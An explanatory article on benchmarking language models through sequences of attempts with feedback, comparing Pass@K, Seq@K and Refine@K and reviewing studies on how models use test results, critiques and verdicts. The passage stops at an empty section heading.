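# Evaluating AI problem-solving through sequences of tasks with feedback

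## What single questions leave out, and how a task sequence is built

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track their progress. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble a written exam. The model gives one answer to each of many unrelated questions, and its score is the share it gets right. In other evaluations, the system acts, receives some information about the result, and acts again, on the same problem or a later one that resembles it. Its score then depends partly on how it uses that information.

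### How a single-question benchmark works

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a typical example, a set of 164 short programming problems called HumanEval. For each problem, the model receives a function's name and description and writes the code. A program then runs the code against an average of 7.7 tests, and the problem counts as solved only if the code passes all of them. The paper's model, OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems when given one attempt at each.

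The model starts each problem without seeing its work on earlier ones, so a tester can shuffle the problems, or run all 164 at once on separate machines, and expect the same score. *EvaLearn* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and two Chinese university groups, calls this parallel evaluation.

The design assumes that each question contains everything needed to answer it, that the order of the questions carries no information, and that the test measures what the system could already do before it began. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes the last assumption explicit, saying that designers choose standard benchmark items to be diverse and independent, and that the items test what a model learned in training. This is reasonable for a test of medical knowledge or algebra.

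Single-question benchmarks fit some kinds of work badly. A programmer who has just joined a company is slow in her first week because she does not know where anything is in the code or which conventions the team follows. By the second month she is much faster, although her general skill has hardly changed. Testing her with a single-question benchmark would mean having her write one function, erasing her memory, and then giving her a function from a different company.

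A single question can still involve a lot of work. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens (word fragments) before it submits its answer, which earns one point or none. The model gets the output of its code, but it isn't told whether its answer is right while it can still change it.

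### The working vocabulary

Suppose the new programmer's first job is to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The complete fix she submits for review is an *attempt*. Each action she takes along the way, such as opening a file or running a search, is a *step*. *Feedback* is any information about an attempt or a step that reaches her before she acts again, such as an error message or a colleague's remark. The *grader* decides whether the fix is good enough, and the *critic* writes the comments. At her company, one senior colleague may do both jobs, but a benchmark often uses a test program as the grader and a language model as the critic.

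An AI system also has a *harness*, the software that gives the model its context, memory and tools. The harness can affect performance as much as the model does. EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar game-like environments.

A run is *stateful* if the system has access to what happened earlier in the sequence and *stateless* if it does not. Asawa and colleagues write a stateless system's response as π(x_t), which depends only on the current problem, and a stateful system's as π(x_t, H_{t−1}), where the history H_{t−1} holds every earlier problem and the reward earned on it. The history can be kept in a file of notes or in the model's context. The same model can run either way, and its *gain* is the difference between its two scores on the same problems.

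### Several attempts without feedback: Pass@K

Testers often let a model try a problem more than once. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the problems. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues collect n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as K, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

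where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that K attempts, picked at random from the n, all turn out to be failures.

Say a model makes ten attempts at the invoice bug and three work. Pass@1 is then 0.30. Pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53, and Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^K, gives 0.51 for Pass@2 and 0.83 for Pass@5, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

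In real results the rise is often smaller, because a model tends to solve the same problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, on 48 problems. Each run solved six (13%), and together they solved eight (17%), so four problems were solved both times. If every problem had a one-in-eight chance of being solved in each run, the two runs together would have solved about eleven.

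A high Pass@K also leaves open how to identify the correct answer among the K attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. That figure assumes an oracle, a way of knowing in advance which program passes the tests. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from one attempt.

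Chen and colleagues proposed repeated sampling as an approximation of real programming, which they describe as rounds of trying approaches and fixing bugs. But the approximation leaves out what a programmer learns from each failure. Pass@5 is like having five copies of the new programmer work on the invoice bug separately. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this measure blind to feedback. They propose Seq@K, the chance of success within K attempts when feedback follows every failed one. With K = 5, this is like giving a single programmer five tries, with a review after each failure.

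### Four designs

A *task sequence* is an ordered series of attempts or problems in which earlier experience can help with later work. Four designs are common, and they differ in what carries over from one attempt or problem to the next.

| Design | What stays the same | What carries over | The new programmer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | One problem | Failed attempts and the comments on them | The invoice fix comes back from review and she tries again |
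| Related problems | The rules behind the problems | Knowledge of how this codebase works | She works through forty requests in the same codebase |
| Exploration | One unfamiliar environment | What earlier moves revealed | She gets an undocumented program and has to run it to find out what it does |
| One long task | One goal | The unfinished work, mistakes included | She moves the whole invoicing system to a new database |

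Retries are the easiest sequences to build, since almost any existing question set with a grader will do. Yen and colleagues used seven variants of published benchmarks. A series of related problems takes far more effort to build. Asawa and colleagues require that the problems share some hidden structure, that early problems reveal part of it, and that no model could know it from training. They conclude that combining items from existing benchmarks cannot work, because those items share no structure to discover. One of the tasks they built instead places an agent (a model that acts through tools) in an unfamiliar codebase.

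Exploration differs from both in that nobody states the problem. Working out what counts as success is part of the test.

A long task is technically a single attempt with many steps, but it belongs with the sequences because each step changes the conditions for the next. For example, a bad edit to the invoicing system stays in the code until someone notices it, whereas every call to Python in FrontierMath starts fresh, so a bad calculation remains only in the model's notes.

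Feedback can also come from different sources, and a test may include one but not another. *SWE-Together* (2026), a coding benchmark that replays recorded sessions between people and agents, distinguishes tests in which the agent works in a realistic code repository on a fixed request from tests in which the user changes the request through corrections and new requirements. In a test with a fixed request, an agent may run hundreds of commands without ever having to respond to a user who says it misunderstood.

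### Where the idea came from

Psychologists debated the limits of exams long before computer scientists did. In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that testing what a child can do alone misses what the child can do with help. He described two children who both tested at the level of an eight-year-old. With hints, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other could only solve problems meant for nine-year-olds. Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist who worked with immigrant children with low intelligence scores, later developed a procedure in which the examiner teaches during the test and records how the child responds. Elena Grigorenko and Robert Sternberg reviewed this work, known as dynamic testing, in 1998. They thought it was promising but found the evidence for it uneven. One difficulty is that an examiner who adapts the help to each child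 is not giving every child the same test.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers normally tested programs on sequences from the start. They plot reward against the number of trials, and the resulting learning curve shows how fast the program improves and where it levels off. Language models had already done most of their learning before they were tested, so exam-style tests suited them better.

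Two benchmarks from 2023 reintroduced feedback. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT from eight existing datasets, cutting 29,307 problems down to 586. A model had up to five turns per problem. In each turn it could run Python code or propose a solution, but it could propose at most two solutions per problem. If the first was wrong, the model received a fixed sentence saying so. In a condition with more feedback, GPT-4 played the user and commented on every turn. The score was the share of problems solved within k turns, with a new run for each k. Across 20 models, each extra turn with tools added 1 to 8 percentage points, and GPT-4's comments added 2 to 17.

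The way Wang and colleagues chose the problems somewhat inflates those slopes. They removed every problem that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns, so early scores on the remaining problems were bound to be low. GPT-3.5 itself solved 2.7% with one turn and 36.2% with five, and part of that increase comes from the filter.

*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) adapts reinforcement learning by replacing the numerical reward with feedback in sentences. Its eight sets of problems range from writing poems under syllable rules to parking a simulated car. A tester can switch three types of feedback on or off: how well the agent did, why an earlier action was bad, and what to try next. To keep agents from relying on familiar wording or layouts, the software paraphrases its instructions and, in some problems, reshuffles hidden details such as which rooms connect. The models of 2023 are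 obsolete, but later benchmarks still have to decide what the feedback should contain and how to keep the task unfamiliar.

### Three separate arguments for sequences

People usually give the reasons for sequences together, though they are separate claims and the evidence for them is not equally good.

**Deployed systems work in loops.** The data here come mostly from programming. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, draws on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. In about 53% of the 13,530 sessions that changed any code, the user began by describing a clear symptom but had no view of its cause. Such a request lacks some of the information needed to answer it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes two other large studies. Tang and colleagues studied 11,579 sessions and found that developers usually refine a task as they go rather than specifying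 it at the outset. Baumann and colleagues found that only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version.

The dataset behind that 44% has since grown, and the corresponding figure for September 2026 in *SWE-chat* (2026) is 59.4%. The rise may not reflect better agents, because the newer release covers more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of tools. *SWE-chat* also classifies user pushback as correcting the agent, rejecting its work, or reporting that the result is broken. A single-question benchmark gives the model none of this feedback.

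People use AI interactively on a large scale. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding tool, from roughly 235,000 people over about half a year. The evidence outside programming is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that about 73% of 94,000 ChatGPT conversations had more than one turn, but users had chosen to share these conversations. These findings establish that exams omit much of what happens in use, but whether exam scores therefore lead people to pick the wrong system is a separate question.

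One-shot scores cannot show learning, because every item begins from a fresh start. Two systems with the same average may perform very differently when given a second chance. In MINT, Claude 2 solved 26.3% of the problems with one turn, while Claude Instant 1 solved 12.1%. With five turns, Claude 2 solved 39.6% and Claude Instant 1 solved 45.7%.

Recent models show the same spread. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), coding agents wrote programs for robots and revised them over two rounds of feedback. GPT-6 Sol improved by 20 points in sessions of about three minutes. DeepSeek V4 improved by only 6 points, although it took the most turns and produced over twenty times as much reasoning per round. Across ten combinations of model and settings, improvement had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the number of turns and 0.09 with the amount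 of reasoning. Ten is a small sample, but these results don't support the idea that more activity means more learning. Another model, Opus 5.5, made few edits and also had the highest starting score, 67%, which shows why improvement is hard to interpret without the starting score.

A fixed question set saturates when the best systems answer nearly all of it, and it can then no longer rank them. This happened to FrontierMath Tier 4 within fourteen months of its launch in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026); Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which would be three problems out of 48. Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, and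 Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, so the first and last scores come from slightly different sets, but those changes are too small to explain the rise.

Saturation is the weakest of the three reasons to prefer sequences, though, because a harder exam also restores room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none. Interactive tests can also become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3.

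### What speaks for single questions

Single questions are usually cheaper. Wang and colleagues note that one of their source datasets has 7,405 questions, so five turns each would take at least 37,025 calls to the model. Feedback adds to the cost. Human annotators needed 96 seconds per comment, or about $90 for a hundred comments, so MINT used GPT-4 instead, which brought a full evaluation down to around $100. Exam questions can also run in parallel, while the second attempt in a sequence has to wait for the first. Hard exams are still expensive, though. Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 running one model on the 68 Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 per problem.

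Single questions are also easier to reproduce, because another laboratory needs only the questions, the grader and the model's settings. For a sequence, it also needs every detail of the feedback, and Yen and colleagues state that a Seq@K figure is well defined only once the tester has specified what the feedback contains. Small conventions matter too, such as the rule in *UserSWE* that a turn in which the agent leaves the code unchanged uses up half a turn of the budget instead of a whole one. The same benchmark limits the problem by drawing the simulated user's changes of behavior in advance, so that every agent faces the same changes on the same task.

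In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue for fixed questions because company announcements are hard to interpret. Companies announce the open problems their AI has solved but not the rest, so "announced solutions are a numerator without a denominator." Outsiders often cannot tell how much computing a solution took or how much a mathematician guided it. A fixed set of questions with a fixed budget and no human guidance removes those doubts. The concern about guidance applies directly to task sequences, because a helpful critic may supply the insight that the system gets credit for.

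Failures are easier to diagnose when each question stands alone. If the new programmer gets one isolated function wrong, a reviewer can read it and see why, but a failure on the thirtieth request of forty may come from misreading the codebase on the third. Yen and colleagues note that success in long interactions depends jointly on planning, tool use, keeping track of the situation and using feedback, and the final score does not separate them.

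The statistics are simpler for the same reason. When items are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 percentage points for Codex's 28.8% on 164 problems. In a sequence, one early misunderstanding can cause ten later errors, which together provide little more information than a single error.

When a model retries questions from an existing benchmark, its first attempt is an ordinary single-question result, so the tester can report it alongside the later scores without extra runs. The robotics study does this with its starting scores. In a series of related problems, only the first is free of earlier experience. To learn what the system would have scored without its history, the tester has to run the whole series again with nothing carried over between problems.

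## Retrying one problem after feedback

The simplest task sequence is another try at the same problem. Yen and colleagues define the procedure for Seq@K as a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and submits an attempt.
2. The grader marks the attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. After a pass, the run stops and the problem counts as solved.
4. After a fail, the software adds the attempt and a piece of feedback to the history.
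5. The model receives the problem again, along with the whole history, and submits a revision. The loop returns to step 2 until an attempt passes or the model has used all K.

In the coding runs, the feedback covers at most two of the tests the code failed. For each, it gives the call, the right answer and what the code returned. The new programmer might get a note that the invoice for March 31 shows April 1.

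### The formula and a worked example

The formulas for Pass@K and Seq@K differ only in what the model has in front of it when it writes each attempt:

Pass@K = (1/N) Σ_i E[max_t V_i(Y_{i,t})], with each Y_{i,t} drawn from π(· | x_i)

Seq@K = (1/N) Σ_i E[max_t V_i(Y_{i,t})], with each Y_{i,t} drawn from π(· | x_i, H_{i,t−1})

Here N is the number of problems, x_i is the i-th problem, and Y_{i,t} is the model's t-th attempt at it. V_i is the grader's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the maximum is 1 if any of the K attempts passes. E averages over the randomness in the model's answers. The history H_{i,t−1} contains the earlier attempts at this one problem and the feedback on them.

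For a single problem, let q_t be the chance that attempt t succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. Then Seq@K is 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_K). Pass@K is the special case in which every q_t equals q_1, because the model starts fresh each time.

Suppose models A and B each have a 20% chance of fixing the invoice bug on a fresh attempt. With three independent attempts, both have a Pass@3 of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. Suppose instead that a reviewer comments after each failure. Model A uses the comments, and its chance rises to 50% on the second and third attempts, so its Seq@3 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.80. Model B mostly repeats what it wrote before, and its chance falls to 5% on those attempts, so its Seq@3 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.28, which is lower than its Pass@3.

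Ties like this occur in practice. On ten tasks about applying an unfamiliar system of rules, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved none in five independent attempts. With feedback, they solved seven, six and three respectively.

Seq@K takes more work to estimate than Pass@K. The usual Pass@K formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independence between them as one of its two critical assumptions. Revisions depend on earlier attempts and feedback, so a tester has to run whole sequences and average the outcomes. The first three attempts of a five-attempt run can also be used to estimate Seq@3, although a model told it has five attempts may behave differently from one told it has three.

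### What Yen and colleagues tested

Two of the seven benchmark variants, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, contain short programming problems in which one function builds on another, and a program runs the tests. AdvancedIF checks whether a model follows complex instructions. HealthBench covers medical questions, and ResearchRubrics covers research reports. The last two, DKR (domain knowledge reasoning) and RSA (rule system application), come from CLBench, which tests learning from material in the prompt and is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench.

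Outside programming, a language model grades each attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The passing standard is strict. On DKR, for example, an attempt that meets 17 of 18 criteria fails.

The study includes 16 models and 471 runs, but each benchmark tests only some of the models, from three on RSA to ten on AdvancedIF. The task sets are small, with 30 tasks in most of the rubric-graded comparisons and 40 or 45 in the programming ones. In a set of 30, each task accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

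### Rankings and gaps between models

On AdvancedIF, Sonnet 4.6 came last of seven models under Pass@5, with 50%. Under Seq@5, it solved all 30 tasks and tied for first with three other models. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33.3 points under Pass@5 to 6.7 under Seq@5.

Much of that result is a ceiling effect. The gap of 6.7 points is two tasks out of 30, and the worst model still solved 28. The feedback gave the grader's verdict on every rubric item, so each model received a list of what remained to be done. Feedback this complete makes most strong models score about the same. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect on 1,000 problems with checklists. When the feedback named the unmet items, Claude Opus 4.1 went from about 19% to 98.4% in five turns, and most large models passed 90%. When it had to find the faults itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved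 by only 1.8 points.

In programming the gaps went the other way.

| Model | MBPP Pro, Pass@5 | MBPP Pro, Seq@5 | HumanEval Pro, Pass@5 | HumanEval Pro, Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 97.8% | 25.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 77.0% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 67.4% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.8 to 51.7 points, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from last place to second. The 95% interval for the change in the gap is 12.5 to 52.5 points, so we can be fairly confident that the gap grew, even with only 40 tasks. On MBPP Pro, the gap grew by 12.6 points, but the interval includes zero.

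The changes in rank on DKR are harder to trust because the models did not all get the same help. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 wrote their own critiques as direct instructions, while the other models received probing questions from GPT-5.2.

### Choosing a model

Suppose a company wants to use one of the four models in the table to write code, with test results as feedback, but can try each on only ten problems. Yen and colleagues simulated this choice. They split each programming benchmark in half, drew ten problems from one half, and picked the model with the highest score on them. They then measured that model's Seq@5 on the other half.

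On HumanEval Pro, the models selected by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the held-out problems, while those selected by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. The interval for the difference is wide, from 6.8 to 44.7 points. On MBPP Pro, the figures were 90.2% for Pass@5 and 98.4% for Seq@3. Testing by Seq@3 also cost slightly less on average, at $0.81 per selection on HumanEval Pro, compared with $1.02 for Pass@5.

Pass@5 did so badly there because three of the four models in the table have Pass@5 scores within 3.3 points of each other, and a sample of ten problems can hardly separate them. Choosing by Pass@5 was no better than choosing a model at random, which would give an average Seq@5 score of 72.5%.

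The advantage of Seq@3 is not very surprising, because the held-out measure was a longer version of the same test with the same kind of feedback. The experiment supports the modest rule that buyers should test models under the conditions in which the models will work. It tested only four candidates, two clearly stronger than the others, and it compared Seq@K with Pass@5 but not with other ways of spending the same money on independent attempts.

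Feedback also changed the success rate that models could reach at a given cost. On DKR, no model solved more than about 14% of the tasks in five independent attempts, whereas Opus 4.7 reached 50% with feedback. The DKR costs include only the model that answers, so a company that also pays for a separate critic would spend more.

### Why the scores agree and the improvements do not

Yen and colleagues compared Pass@5 and Seq@5 over 26 model-benchmark pairs, leaving out programming, and found a rank correlation of 0.68. Both scores include the first attempt, which the model makes without feedback, so a model that is good at the task tends to score well on both.

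Subtracting Pass@1 from Pass@5 removes the first attempt's score and leaves the improvement from extra independent attempts. Subtracting Seq@1 from Seq@5 does the same for attempts with feedback. The correlation between the two improvements was −0.08. On AdvancedIF, for example, Gemini 3 Flash improved more than Sonnet 4.6 with independent attempts (30 points versus 13) but less with feedback (43 points versus 60).

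Both correlations are less informative than they look. All seven AdvancedIF pairs score at least 50% on Pass@5 and at least 93% on Seq@5, and every other pair scores far lower on both. The published scores for the other 19 pairs give a correlation of only about 0.2, so most of the 0.68 comes from AdvancedIF being easier than the other benchmarks.

The interval around the correlation of −0.08 runs from −0.47 to 0.31. It should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the 26 pairs as independent even though they share models and benchmarks. In 11 pairs, independent retries added nothing, which leaves little variation to correlate. For each pair, the researchers also used the feedback setting with the highest Seq@5. The data are enough to reject a strong link between the two kinds of improvement, but not a weak one.

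There is a further problem with subtracting scores, which is that a model starting at 67% cannot improve by more than 33 points. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, divide the improvement by the room that was left:

(accuracy after K attempts − accuracy after one) / (1 − accuracy after one)

By this measure, Qwen3.6 Max scores 1.0 on AdvancedIF, where it went from 67% to 100%, and Opus 4.7 scores 0.5 on DKR, where it went from 0% to 50%. Opus 4.7 scores lower even though its raw improvement was larger.

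Their own experiments, with 13 open-weight models on four sets of problems, also show that skill on the first try differs from skill at using feedback. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B on mathematics, programming and language puzzles, but Gemma usually improved much more and finished ahead. Each set had 300 to 512 problems, so these results are more reliable than those from the 26 pairs.

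### When the improvement arrives

Two models with the same Seq@5 may get there at different speeds. The *early-gain share* is the part of the total improvement that comes from the first retry, and the *last-gain share* is the part that comes from the final one:

early-gain share = (Seq@2 − Seq@1) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

last-gain share = (Seq@5 − Seq@4) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

On DKR, Gemini 3 Flash had an early-gain share of 0.86 and a last-gain share of zero, so a user could stop after two or three tries and lose little. Opus 4.7's shares were 0.33 and 0.07, which suggests that a sixth attempt might still have helped. These shares are unstable. Gemini's 0.86 is only six tasks out of seven, and Qwen3.6 Max had an early-gain share of 0.20 in one setup but 0.50 and 0.57 in two others with a different critic, grader and wording.

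In larger samples, early retries usually help most. In Cupiał and colleagues' runs of ten attempts, the second attempt brought 31% to 58% of the total improvement, depending on the problem set. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at HumanEval problems, with error messages as feedback. The first retry brought the largest gain for every model.

Some of this pattern comes from the measure itself. Only the problems the model has failed remain after each round, so the remaining set gets harder on average even if the model uses feedback equally well throughout.

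### How revisions fail

Some models resubmit the same answer after feedback. In the programming runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the tests called a function named any_account_below_zero, and the feedback showed that name. On its fourth attempt, Qwen described the mismatch in names as a copying error in the problem but kept the old name in its code. Sonnet renamed the function on its second attempt and passed.

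In other revisions, the model changes a part of its answer that the feedback didn't criticize. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an advisor on side jobs who must decline unrelated questions, and a user asks whether AI has made painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered, and the feedback was that it should have declined. Over the next four attempts, GPT-5.2 kept making its case about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions.

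To find out how common this is, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 842 revisions against the feedback before them. It judged that 22% satisfied none of the requests, 34% satisfied some, and 44% satisfied all. A second Claude model chose the same category for 80% of a sample, with less agreement on DKR. No person labeled the revisions, and some of the tested models were Claude models, although the labeler was not told which model wrote each revision.

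A revision can satisfy every request in the feedback and still fail because it breaks something that worked before. GPT-5.2 had to write a podcast review that met 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16, the second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third failed 4 and 16, and the fourth failed only 4. The fifth attempt fixed 4 but broke 11 again, so the problem counts as unsolved.

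Small rates of breakage add up under such a strict rule. On DKR, when the critic knew the rubric, the best attempt failed 2.1% of the criteria that the first attempt had met. If each criterion breaks independently at that rate, about a third of otherwise finished tasks with 18 criteria would fail.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) measures these two problems separately in revised research reports. The incorporation rate is the share of requested changes that the revision makes in full, and the break rate is the share of previously covered criteria whose scores fall after revision. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), the third version of a report tended to be better than the second if the second was weak, and worse if it was already decent.

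Seq@K partly hides this kind of damage because the run stops as soon as an attempt passes. A user without a grader may ask for another revision of a good answer and get a worse one.

Feedback can also be correct but too narrow. In the coding tasks of *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a simulated user reports what went wrong without stating the rule behind it. The strongest models fixed 45% of the reported requirements at the next submission and another 15% at the one after. The other 40% remained unfixed after both submissions, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when they had the full specification. The most common mistake was to fix the reported error without satisfying the rule behind it. The new programmer would make this mistake if she corrected the invoice for March 31 but left every other month-end date wrong.

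### Refine@K, an earlier version

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar measure, Refine@K, in *ICPC-Eval*. They collected 118 problems from 11 contests of the ICPC, a programming competition for university teams. Teams in these contests average 1.95 submissions per problem solved, so a score that allows only one try does not match how the contest works.

Refine@K also counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts passes, but it gives the model less context than Seq@K, which normally includes every earlier attempt. For attempt i, the model is given only the problem, attempt i − 1, and the feedback on that attempt, so it can return to an idea that already failed two attempts earlier.

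The feedback follows contest practice. If the code does not compile, the model gets the compiler's message. If it fails an example from the problem statement, the model gets the wrong output and the expected one. If it fails a hidden test, the model gets only the type of error, such as a wrong answer or exceeding the time limit.

o3-mini High had the top Refine@5 score, 28.8%. The more useful experiment compares QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. The models in each pair share a base model, but only the first was trained in long reasoning. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 solved more problems under Refine@K than under Pass@K at every K. The other two did better with independent attempts, as model B did in the worked example.

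Reasoning training does not guarantee this result. On another set of contest problems, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts beat sequential ones for all three reasoning models it tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers still use Refine@K, for example in *CP-Agent* (2026).

### Is the comparison with Pass@K fair?

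Under Seq@K, a model receives information that it does not get under Pass@K. A test result that includes the expected output reveals part of what the grader checks, and a list of unmet criteria reveals more. If a model's Seq@5 is higher than its Pass@5, the difference may therefore reflect the value of this information and be a poor measure of the model's skill in using it.

The programming benchmarks contained an extreme case of this. In 15 of the 100 original tasks, the tests called a function that the problem never named, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. Yen and colleagues removed these tasks from their main comparisons. They searched only for mismatched names, however, so any other missing detail that the feedback supplies would still favor Seq@K.

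The objection applies to the difference between one model's two scores. It is weaker when several models receive the same feedback, as in the AdvancedIF and programming comparisons, because they all get the same kind of extra information. A company whose users will report errors anyway also has no reason to test without such reports. And extra information cannot fully explain the difference, since Sonnet 4.6 solved 62% of HumanEval Pro when told only that its code had failed, compared with 36% with independent attempts.

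A tester needs a third condition to isolate the effect of feedback, in which the model sees its earlier attempts and tries again without comments. Cupiał and colleagues included this condition and found that, on competition mathematics, ten attempts without comments raised accuracy by 20.7 points, while ten with comments from the best available critic raised it by 36.9. Retrying alone also accounted for roughly half of the improvement on their other three problem sets. They chose the best critic for each model after seeing the results, so the true contribution of the comments may be smaller.

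*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) made a similar comparison on flawed answers from real conversations. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without being told what it was, and in 89% with the user's feedback. A small model fixed it in 26% and 53% of cases, respectively.

Showing a model its own failed attempt can make it less likely to solve the problem on a retry. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three very small code models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Four fresh attempts solved 26 of the cases. Four attempts in which the model saw its own failed code solved only 8, and adding the facts of the test failure brought the number back up to 26. For these models, feedback only offset the harm from seeing the failed code, so starting fresh without feedback worked just as well. Much larger models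 may not have this weakness.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to give both methods the same amount of computation. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) did this and found that models that repaired their code often did no better than models that made fresh attempts, especially when little computation was allowed. Arimbur repeated the comparison with newer models on HumanEval. After five tries, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the problems with repair and 79.9% with fresh attempts, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts. Repair used about half as many tokens for the larger model, but at least part of that difference arose because repair stopped at the first success, while the fresh attempts always ran to five.

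## What the feedback reveals and who gives it

How much a retry helps a model depends largely on what the feedback reveals. A reviewer who returns the new programmer's invoice fix could write one sentence or hand over the corrected code, and feedback in benchmarks covers the same range.

| Feedback | What the reviewer might send back |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict | "This doesn't work." |
| Raw test output | "The invoice for March 31 shows April 1." |
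| Critique | "Check how you convert time zones." |
| Critique written with the rubric in view | "Invoices that already went out must keep their old dates." |
| The answer | The corrected code |

The order is only rough, because a critic who doesn't know what the grader will check can write a page of feedback that is less useful than one failed test. If the feedback contains the whole answer, a retry mostly measures copying. A worked answer can still help with the next problem in a series, and EvaLearn tests this.

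### How a verdict changes the odds

Even feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong makes a problem easier if there are few possible answers. Suppose a system has no information about the subject of a four-option question. If it guesses at random from all four options each time, its chance of success within K tries is 1 − (3/4)^K. If it rules out each option marked wrong, its chance is K/4.

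| Tries | Guessing afresh | Eliminating wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 43.75% | 50% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 75% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 100% |

Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It scores 55% with one try, 70% with two tries if it is told whether the first was right, and 100% with four. The model has learned nothing about the subject, so the rise from 55% to 70% doesn't show skill at using feedback.

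One solution is to leave out multiple-choice questions. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, removed them from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, before letting models submit up to 999 answers per run. Six models worked on five benchmarks in two conditions. They learned whether each answer was correct in one condition and received only the message "Your answer has been saved" in the other. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. Learning whether answers were correct mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

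Models are surprisingly bad at eliminating wrong answers. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten tries at each question and showed them all their earlier answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. On GPQA, a set of science questions that normally have four options, Llama 4 Maverick reached 85.9% when told only whether each answer was right. A guesser who crossed off each wrong option would have reached 100% by the fourth try. A model can therefore score below K/4, which is what this guesser would score.

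### What a critic needs to know

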